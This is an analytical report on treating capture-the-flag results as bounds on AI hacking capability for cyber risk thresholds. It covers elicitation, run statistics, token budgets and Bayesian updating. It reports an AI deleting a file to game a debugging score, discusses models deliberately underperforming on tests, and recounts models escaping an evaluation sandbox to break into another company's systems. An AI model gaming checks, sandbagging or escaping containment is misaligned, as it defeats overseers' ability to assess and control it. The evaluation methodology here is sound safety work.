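# Treating capture-the-flag results as bounds on AI hacking capability when setting cyber risk thresholds

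## Capture-the-flag tests and the cyber thresholds they inform

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. Students and security professionals have competed in CTFs for decades. AI developers and government institutes now use them to test language models, because a model that reaches the flag on its own has shown some of the skills needed for a real cyberattack. Several developers have published policies that require extra safeguards before they release a model whose hacking skills reach a certain threshold, and CTF scores are part of the evidence on whether a model has reached it.

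Capture-the-flag scores can understate or overstate a model's hacking ability. A model may fail a task that it would have solved with better tools or a larger budget, or solve one only because the solution was in its training data. Anyone using these scores to set safeguards first has to work out how to interpret them.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a very easy task hides a short message by moving every letter three places along the alphabet. The model gets a file containing the result, a command line on an isolated computer, and a prompt stating that the file holds an enciphered message and that the flag has the form FLAG{...}. It opens the file and finds IODJ{JUHHQ_WHDSRW}. If the first four letters stand for FLAG, the shift must be three. The model writes a few lines of code to undo the shift, gets FLAG{GREEN_TEAPOT} and submits it. A grading program checks this against the stored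 answer and, because they match, records the task as solved.

No human has to judge the quality of the work, so CTFs are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute. But they give no credit for partial progress. A model that worked out the shift and then ran out of budget scores zero, the same as a model that never opened the file.

Evaluators run many such tasks, most of them far harder than this one, in fields such as cryptography, forensics, web security and flaws in compiled programs. The score is the share of tasks that the model solves, but it depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of 40 tasks. It solves 24 tasks every time, 6 tasks on exactly one attempt, and 10 tasks never. To measure what the model can do with a few tries, evaluators can count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. To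 measure how reliably it succeeds, they can average over all 200 attempts, which gives 126 successes, or 63%.

Evaluators also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, budget, attempts or extra training. In CTFs, elicitation usually includes direct access to a command line and hacking tools, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers have no common standard for elicitation, so their scores are difficult to compare. Two models that both score 60% may differ in capability if one company spent weeks on a good set of tools and the other used a bare prompt.

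### Other tests of hacking ability

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-step attack by getting in, moving between machines and reaching some objective. This is closer to a real operation than an isolated puzzle is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the results can still mislead when the network has no defenders to notice the intrusion and shut it down.

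Vulnerability benchmarks test whether a model can reproduce or exploit known, catalogued flaws in real software. Examples include CVE-Bench, which OpenAI cites, and CyberGym, which Anthropic cites. The labels overlap somewhat, since Cybench, which Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite, is named as a benchmark but consists of CTF tasks.

All of these test a model working alone. In expert red-teaming, security professionals work with the model, ask it for help finding or exploiting flaws, and follow up on whatever looks worrying. They can find things that no fixed suite contains, though the result depends a good deal on who did the probing. A human uplift study is a controlled trial in which one group does security tasks with the model, another does them with a search engine or some other existing resource, and the researchers measure the difference. Of these methods, only the uplift study directly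 measures how much the model adds to what a person can do, and several developers have written their thresholds in those terms.

### What the frameworks require

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a typical structure. The company identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without added protections, tests its models against those levels, and plans the protections it will apply when a model reaches one.

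A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compares several possible triggers for such safeguards and finds that computing power is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more risk. An estimate of the risk itself would be the most direct trigger, but nobody can yet make one reliably. Capability thresholds have become the most common choice for cyber because they track risk more closely than computing power does and are easier to assess than risk itself.

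OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Misreading a score near Critical therefore affects what the company may do with a model internally.

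### The thresholds themselves

The Forum's report includes a table of its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Some entries are now more out of date than others.

Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without changing its cyber threshold. OpenAI's two thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its framework, and the company was still using them in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discussed an unreleased model, Astra, in terms of the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the two thresholds may not last much longer.

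Anthropic's entry is out of date because the Forum took it from an older edition of the company's policy. That entry concerned the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic (2026) calls the version of 24 February 2026 a comprehensive rewrite. The table of thresholds in the latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyber.

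The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to do at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

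Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability. The *Claude Opus 4.8 system card* (2026) has a section of cyber evaluations, separate from those run under the Responsible Scaling Policy. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic wrote it to meet a Californian transparency law and introduced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). CTF scores for Claude models can therefore still inform policy under this framework, although most outside readers would look first at the Responsible Scaling Policy.

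In the table, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened target is a system that its owner has patched and configured to resist attack.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Where the wording stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Framework of April 2025, as given by the Frontier Model Forum; rewrite announced August 2026 |
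| OpenAI, Critical | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human intervention; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | As above |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Google, April 2026 |
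| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy; tiers for cyber offence in the separate compliance framework | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, automatically and from end to end | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | As above |
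| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | As above |

Meta's three rows carry the wording of January 2026, and any later revision by the company would supersede them.

### The gap between a score and a threshold

CTF scores are percentages, but none of these thresholds contains a percentage. In late 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Performance on that exercise rose fast, but the wording of the High threshold does not settle whether a score of 76%, or even 95%, amounts to removing the bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

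CTF tasks differ from attacks on "hardened" systems because the task designer puts a flaw in the system and makes sure that a path leads from it to the flag. The prompt indicates that a solution exists and what it looks like. A real intruder has neither piece of information, and may spend weeks on a system that has no usable way in. The Frontier Model Forum lists among the main limits of CTFs that the evaluator gives the model an explicit objective, whereas a real attacker works under ambiguity.

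CTF tasks also differ from searching for zero-days in that someone already knows the answer to every task, because grading requires a known answer. A hard task may use the same skills as searching for an unknown flaw in a web browser, which makes it a reasonable proxy task (a testable stand-in for the real-world capability that a threshold names). But inferring that capability from success on the proxy needs a separate argument. The argument must be stronger for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns many systems and flaws of all severities, than for a claim that the model can sometimes find a bug.

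Google's threshold concerns added harm, which is even further removed from what CTF tests measure. That harm depends on who uses the model, what they could have done without it and how quickly defenders respond. The same CTF score could therefore go with large added harm in some circumstances and almost none in others.

CTF results can also understate the risk from a model, because they test whether it can do the whole task by itself. A model could fail at that and still greatly help a person who can get past the steps where it gets stuck. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's High threshold, saying that it requires automation, yet AI systems might hugely boost human attackers before they automate anything. The post also calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. The charge of vagueness seems fair, and it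 applies well beyond OpenAI. The Forum itself says that developers have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift and little agreement on what counts as best-practice security.

One could close the gap by writing the test result into the threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, does this. The August 2025 text has a tier for models that can autonomously carry out damaging attacks at no more than the cost of human experts. It treats a model as having reached that tier once it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An evaluator could check that, but it would still be uncertain whether eight hours and 50% are the right cutoffs and whether challenges of that length resemble the attacks people worry about. METR does not present the document as a recommendation,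 and none of the thresholds in the table above works this way.

### Evidence from several tests

The Frontier Model Forum concluded in a February 2026 report that a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It advises developers to use multiple evaluations and other sources of evidence, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The report is based on discussions among experts from the member firms, which did not test different combinations to see which predicted best. Still, these firms make the threshold decisions and have little reason to overstate their uncertainty. Anthropic similarly concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed its own thresholds.

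What the Forum offers in the meantime is a list of abilities to look for:

- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- attacking a hardened target autonomously

For each, the evaluator should ask whether the model does significantly better than the resources people already have, then consider the answers together. This advice is sensible and narrows the problem. An evaluator learns more from a strong CTF score combined with weak results on a range than from either alone. But the list has no weights and no rule for resolving conflicting results, so much of the decision still depends on judgement.

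Developers make that judgement under time pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, which is a weaker claim than that Astra had them. If a developer wrongly judges a model to be below a threshold, it may release a capable attack tool without the safeguards its own policy requires. If it wrongly judges the model to be above the threshold, it withholds a tool that defenders could have used to find and patch the flaws attackers would exploit. When a score is uncertain, the person interpreting it has to decide which error to lean towards.

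## Stating what a score is a bound on

Before deciding which error to lean towards, the person interpreting a score has to state which quantity it bounds, and whether from above or below. A lower bound is a value that the true capability meets or exceeds under stated conditions, and an upper bound is a value that it does not exceed. The same score can be a sound lower bound on one quantity and no bound at all on another, so the first step is to separate the quantities.

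### Three quantities

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a command line, some hacking tools and a fixed budget, and the model solves 12 of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. People might use the resulting 30% as evidence about any of these:

- The tested rate is the share of the tasks that the model would solve on average if the evaluator repeated the exercise many times with the same tools, prompts and budget.
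- The achievable rate is the best success rate that anyone could reach on those tasks with the same model, whatever tools, prompts, budget, number of attempts or extra training they chose.
- The real capability is whatever the threshold names, such as building working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

The score estimates the tested rate, which depends on both the model and the setup. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that in tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, the scoring rule, the threat evaluators have in mind and the way they sample can also change the score, even when the model stays the same. These choices can change CTF scores in the same way.

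A score is normally a lower bound on the achievable rate, because the tested setup is one of the setups that someone could choose. The exceptions are scores inflated by luck or by the model having seen the solutions in training. The definition of the achievable rate also needs to limit extra training. With enough of it, a rich developer could turn almost any model into a good hacker, and the rate would depend more on the developer's resources than on the model. A usable definition might allow a skilled team one month and a small fraction of the original training cost.

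A score bounds real hacking capability only with a further argument about how the tasks relate to real attacks, because that capability is not a success rate on the tasks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out four assumptions behind any argument that a model is incapable because it fails tests. The first is that the evaluators can get performance close to the model's ceiling, or know how to extrapolate to it. This covers the step from the tested rate to the achievable rate. The other three concern the step to real attacks, and even perfect elicitation would leave them open: the evaluators have thought of every capability that could lead to harm, their tests cover all of those capabilities, and the tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model does outside the test.

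The term "upper bound" has a second meaning that causes confusion here. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses it for the best an AI agent can achieve under favourable conditions, such as when a person solves a CAPTCHA that blocks it. This is worth looking for, but the best performance observed so far is a lower bound on the achievable rate, since someone else may do better. A report that mentions "upper-bound elicitation" may therefore be describing an attempt to establish a high lower bound rather than an upper bound.

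### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

An evaluator can show that a model can solve a task by finding one setup that works, but showing that it cannot would require every possible setup to fail, and nobody can try them all. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced systems, says that developers can establish a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, but that to argue inability they should show that the model still fails after they have fine-tuned it (trained it further) to succeed.

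*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applied statistical tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities rested on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a simple model of the imbalance in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They order tests by the level of danger each can detect and estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level at which it passes. Because they assume that no system passes a test above its true level, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

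How often the tests miss a dangerous system depends on their sensitivity, which Bova and colleagues write as r. If r is the same at every level, the chance of missing a system that is a distance d past the threshold is e^(−rd). With invented values of 0.5 for r and 2 for d, the chance of a miss is e^(−1), or 37%. Tripling the sensitivity cuts it to 5%. When a system reaches the threshold, d is zero and the chance of a miss is 100%, so in this model the tests always detect a crossing late.

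Nobody knows r for a real CTF suite, and Bova and colleagues concede that it will usually be hard to estimate accurately. The model also rules out undeserved successes by assumption, although they do occur. It is still useful because it shows that "the highest level we detected" systematically understates the true level even when every success is real.

One real success in 50 runs shows that a model can solve a task, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliably the model can do so. At the usual 95% confidence, the model's success rate on that task could be as low as 0.1%.

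### Tasks easier than the attack and tasks as hard as it

A test's difficulty determines whether passing or failing it is stronger evidence about real attacks. Suppose the attack of concern requires finding an unknown flaw in well-maintained server software and writing code to exploit it. An easy test might require the model to exploit a flaw planted in a 50-line program. If the model fails after serious effort at elicitation, it probably cannot carry out the real attack either, whereas passing shows only that it meets one of many requirements.

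A hard test might give the model a full-sized server program with an unpublished flaw and no hint about where to look. Success is strong evidence that the model could carry out at least that part of the attack. Failure is weaker evidence that it could not, because a model could fail on this program and still succeed against another.

| Task compared with the real attack | What a failure suggests | What a success suggests |
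|---|---|---|
| Much easier | The model probably cannot carry out the attack, if elicitation was good | Little, beyond one necessary skill |
| About as hard | Some evidence of inability, weaker if the suite has few such tasks | The model can probably carry out similar attacks |
| Harder | Almost nothing | The model can very probably carry out the attack |

The forum post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* draws on experience with biology tests to describe the first row: an AI that fails is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. As models pass the easy tests, developers move to harder ones, and the argument starts again. The same has happened in cyber, where an evaluator cannot use failure on an easy CTF suite as evidence of safety when the model solves most of it.

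*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) advises developers to start with the easiest risk models, the harmful scenarios that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI model that cannot enable those is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ones. To test this with CTFs, the paper replaces the claim that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a suite of vulnerability tasks. It states that this replacement holds only if the suite and the test conditions represent the real world.

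All of this assumes that the evaluator knows how hard the tasks are for a model, which may not match how hard they are for people. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system whose score on a debugging task depended on matching the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. The paper recommends mapping every output that would pass, so the designer can be confident that no route is easier than the intended one. This gives a lower bound on the task's difficulty, which an evaluator needs before treating a success as strong evidence.

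For a failure to be strong evidence, an evaluator instead needs an upper bound on the task's difficulty, meaning that the task must be no harder for the model than the real attack would be. Some common design choices break this condition. Evaluators often cut off internet access for safety, although real attackers have it. Gekker and colleagues also note that misleading variable names can significantly impair a language model's performance. A model might fail a supposedly easy task because of such names and then do well on a real target without them.

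According to another forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, developers may use easier tests or weak elicitation as long as they are running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This makes sense for low-effort early screening. But easier tasks make a failure more informative about real attacks, while weaker elicitation makes it less informative. An evaluator who takes both shortcuts cannot assume that the two effects cancel out.

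### The argument that tests cannot set a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They reason that evaluators see only what a model does in their tests and have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. A model that failed could succeed with more training, better scaffolding (the software through which it uses tools and keeps track of its work) or a new way of interacting with it. They conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

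CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

They also argue that a model partly competent at several components of an attack may pick up the missing pieces from material it reads while working. A model that barely fails every component task could therefore look safe and still be close to succeeding at the whole attack.

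The Naptime result shows that a tested rate can be far below the achievable rate. An evaluator who had doubled the 5% to be cautious would have put the ceiling at 10%. But the result compares a weak first attempt at elicitation with a good later one. It does not show how much higher the rate could go after a good attempt, which is when a careful developer would want to claim a ceiling.

The argument also moves from "evaluators can never be sure" to "a failure is not strong evidence", which does not follow. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. A failure is weak evidence if capable models would fail half the time, but strong evidence, though not proof, if they would fail one time in a hundred.

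*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, instead defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance, and then extrapolates.

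Redwood's bound applies to particular models in a particular setting, whereas Barnett and Thiergart deny that a bound can hold for any use of the model, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. They disagree about whether anyone can defend extrapolating from one setting to other uses. Balesni and colleagues suggest relying on how much elicitation techniques have improved results in the past. That would work if the improvements were fairly regular, but a jump from 5% to 71% suggests that they can be very irregular, at least when the first attempt is poor.

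*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) takes it as well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and adds another reason why. A sufficiently capable model could give whatever answers its evaluator expects from a weaker one, and more effort to draw out its abilities would not help an evaluator who cannot tell the difference. Such deliberate underperformance belongs with the other causes of misleading failures.

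### Whether misuse is an exception

Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators assessing misuse need to consider only what attackers can elicit from a model, not its full potential. If evaluators elicit more from the model than attackers can, the evaluators' best result is an upper bound on what attackers will get. This is a weaker claim than an upper bound on the achievable rate, but it may be enough for deciding whether to release the model.

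The concession holds only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training or by fine-tuning the model for hacking, which outsiders may be unable to do. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart thought that these conditions were feasible in principle but that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet them.

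If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, skilled evaluators with special access, good tools and several weeks could plausibly get more out of it than attackers with little hacking experience. Treating the evaluators' score as a limited upper bound for those attackers therefore looks defensible. The case for an upper bound is weaker if the weights are published, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators did, with no deadline. It is also weaker for a state intelligence service, because its capabilities are classified and outsiders do not know what evaluators would have to outperform.

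An upper bound on what attackers can do also needs an expiry date, because attackers will be able to use tools that did not exist when the evaluators ran their tests. The Naptime scaffolding, one such tool, raised the performance of a model that had not changed.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 0.1% of runs. An evaluator who tries 50 times has a 95% chance of seeing no successes. Attackers who together try 10,000 times should expect about ten, even if they are no more skilled than the evaluator. A score is a ceiling only if the evaluator has accounted for the volume of use as well as the quality of elicitation.

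The concession does not cover what a model does on its own initiative. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to do so. No attacker had asked them to do this, so an upper bound on what attackers can elicit would not have covered it. The incident also gives a lower bound on capability without any argument about proxy tasks, because the models succeeded against real systems.

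The concession therefore allows an upper bound, but only a narrow one. A developer might be able to defend the claim that people without professional hacking experience who use the model through its service are unlikely to solve more than 20% of tasks like these in the next six months. That claim specifies the attackers, their access, the period and the tasks, but it doesn't cover real targets.

### What a number of runs can show

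Sampling error is the easiest source of uncertainty to calculate. If a model's true success rate on a task is p and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 5%, an evaluator who stops after 10 runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no success and missing the capability. With 50 runs, that chance falls to about 8%.

The same formula gives an upper bound when every run fails. The bound is the success rate at which all n runs failing would have a 5% chance, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10 runs this is about 26%, so ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time in that setup.

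| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the tested rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

For larger numbers of runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. Demanding standards need very many runs. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives an example of an acceptable standard for inability: 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting it takes about 4,600 runs per task with no successes. If each run of a hacking task took an hour, that task would use more than six months of machine time, although evaluators could do many runs in parallel. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's procedure checks results as they arrive and can stop early,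 so it needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

Evaluators also have to count runs correctly. Kaur warns that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has carried out only one trial. Likewise, a model that types 200 commands while working on a single CTF task has done one run. An independent run starts from the beginning, with nothing carried over.

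However many runs the evaluator does, these bounds apply only to the success rate in the tested setup. If an evaluator saw 50 successes in 1,000 independent runs with a weak setup, the 95% interval would be narrow, at roughly 4% to 7%. Better scaffolding could still raise the same model's success rate to 71%, because the interval covers only the variation between runs in the original setup.

### Why the tasks are not a sample of real targets

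Doing more runs on the same tasks gives a better estimate of how the model does on those tasks, but adds little information about other tasks. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, which divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the results are within a task. With 40 tasks and 10 runs each, the 400 runs count in full if ρ is zero and are worth about 73 independent runs if ρ is 0.5. If the model always solves a task or always fails it, ρ is 1 and the runs are worth 40. ρ may well be close to 1 for CTF results, since a model that misses the trick in a puzzle is likely to miss it again. Kaur calls the correction a first approximation and recommends modelling the similarity directly when it is large.

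Even 40 independent tasks would not be a random sample of real targets, because designers pick tasks they know can be solved. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a 60% score on a standard set of questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set. But it doesn't support a similar prediction about a company's network, because the questions are not a sample of company networks.

Kaur shows how serious this can be with the example of a model that is excellent at exploiting one type of flaw, tested on a suite that contains no tasks with that flaw. The model could fail every run, giving an upper bound close to zero, and still break into almost every system that has the flaw. Without some assumption that links the suite to real systems, failing every run puts no limit on the model's success against those systems. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their targets and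 will look for the kind of system the model works well against.

Researchers could test the link instead of assuming it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and checking how well performance on a proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks, before extending the findings to less similar ones. It suggests requiring an R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the results. That is a low standard for a decision about safeguards, since almost three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, but it would still be better than the usual practice of asserting that the tasks are relevant.

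### Updating on a failure

Bayes' rule combines a test result with what the evaluator believed beforehand. The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, and the model then fails the suite. A model below the threshold would fail 95% of the time, and one above it would fail 30% of the time because of imperfect elicitation or gaps in the suite.

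Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be above the threshold, and 60 of those would fail. Of the 800 below it, 760 would fail. Models above the threshold would therefore account for 60 of the 820 failures, or 7.3%. The failure lowers the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model is above the threshold from 20% to 7.3%, but does not rule it out.

Now suppose the evaluator had put more work into elicitation, so that a model above the threshold would fail only 5% of the time. Ten of the 200 above the threshold would fail, along with the same 760 below it, so the chance that a failing model is above the threshold would be 10 in 770, or 1.3%. The model fails the suite in both cases, but the second failure is much stronger evidence that it is below the threshold, because a model above it would rarely fail.

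By contrast, an evaluator learns almost nothing when a model fails a suite that is too hard. If models above the threshold failed 90% of the time, 180 of them would fail alongside the 760 below it, and the chance that a failing model is above the threshold would drop only from 20% to 19%.

A pass changes the estimate much more. With the original numbers, 140 models above the threshold and 40 below it pass, so the chance that a passing model is above the threshold rises to 78%. The 40 models below the threshold can pass because this suite is an imperfect measure of the real capability.

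The 30% miss rate is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, which means running the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and counting how often the procedure misses it. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. If no earlier model has reached a capability level, there is no reference model for it, and the evaluator has to estimate the rate by judgement.

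A second failure on the same suite does not justify applying the update again. If the model failed the first time because its tools were bad, it will fail the second time for the same reason. Treating the two failures as independent would wrongly lower the 7.3% to 2.4%. A second test adds much only if it could detect a capability that the first one missed, for example because a different team built the tools.

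The final estimate also depends on the starting one. An evaluator who began at 50%, perhaps because the previous model came close to the threshold, would still be at 24% after the first failure and at 5% with the better elicitation. Two people who agree completely about the test can therefore disagree about what its result implies. Whether a remaining chance of 7.3% is low enough to release the model depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

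## Checking whether a failure shows inability

In the worked example, the 30% chance that a capable model would fail was a guess, and the conclusion depended heavily on it. A tester can replace some of this guesswork by finding out why the runs failed. Sometimes the model could not do the task, but it may also have run out of budget, struggled with poor software, refused the task or faced one that nobody could have solved. More attempts, some human help or further training might have changed the result. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and this weakens any conclusion from failure.

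### Token and time budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. Testers cap the number of tokens in a run to control its cost. A run that reaches the cap before the model finds the flag counts as a failure.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has strong evidence that the token cap matters. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, recent models had up to 100 million tokens per run. They completed more steps as the budget grew, and the strongest was still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who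 capped runs at 10 million tokens would have seen no completions and might have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

The same thing happens with CTFs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models that each had five runs at 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still gaining at the cap. To decide whether a curve is still rising, the paper looks at the last doubling of the budget and calculates

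g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate in percentage points. This gives the gain that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring at the same pace, and the paper calls growth weak if g is below 1. Across 355 runs, one success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.9, and two give 1.9. A curve can therefore count as rising on the strength of two late successes, so the label alone does not show that much more capability is waiting to be found. A flat curve, on the other hand, has met a fairly strict standard.

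On The Last Ones, three of five models were still rising at 100 million tokens by this measure. The oldest model had levelled off after few steps and the newest after many. McFadyen and colleagues think that the oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, so a flat curve at a low level is the pattern to look for when arguing that a model is incapable. (The newest was a later version of the model that was still improving in AISI's earlier report.)

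In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

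A token cap affects long tasks first. AISI finds that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. It estimates that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours at the time of AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI keeps the 2.5 million cap for some published trends so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the cap but solved that task on every attempt without the cap.

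To detect whether the token budget is too small, a tester can plot the success rate against tokens used and count how many failed runs ended at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can produce a false plateau, so a flat curve still needs checking. For example, if a test allows 100 turns and the model uses 20,000 tokens per turn, every run stops at 2 million tokens, and raising the token cap from 10 to 50 million changes nothing. The tester therefore has to relax all the limits together. The agent also needs a way to condense its history, since a long run soon exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once.

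Extra budget does not always help. On the two software engineering benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested, going beyond the usual budgets added only 0.3 and 1.3 points. Scores can reach a real plateau, and finding one after relaxing the limits is some evidence of inability.

Cost is a weaker reason to set a low token cap than one might expect. AISI's runs with a 50 million token cap cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so 355 runs would cost about $3,550. Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that are unlikely to succeed.

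The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost, but stopping there is a poor way to show inability. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at $2 per run and 30% of the time at $8 per run. Each success costs $10 at the smaller budget and about $27 at the larger one. Testing only the smaller budget would understate the model's success rate at the larger one by a third, and some attackers would willingly pay $27 for a success.

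### Tools and agent software

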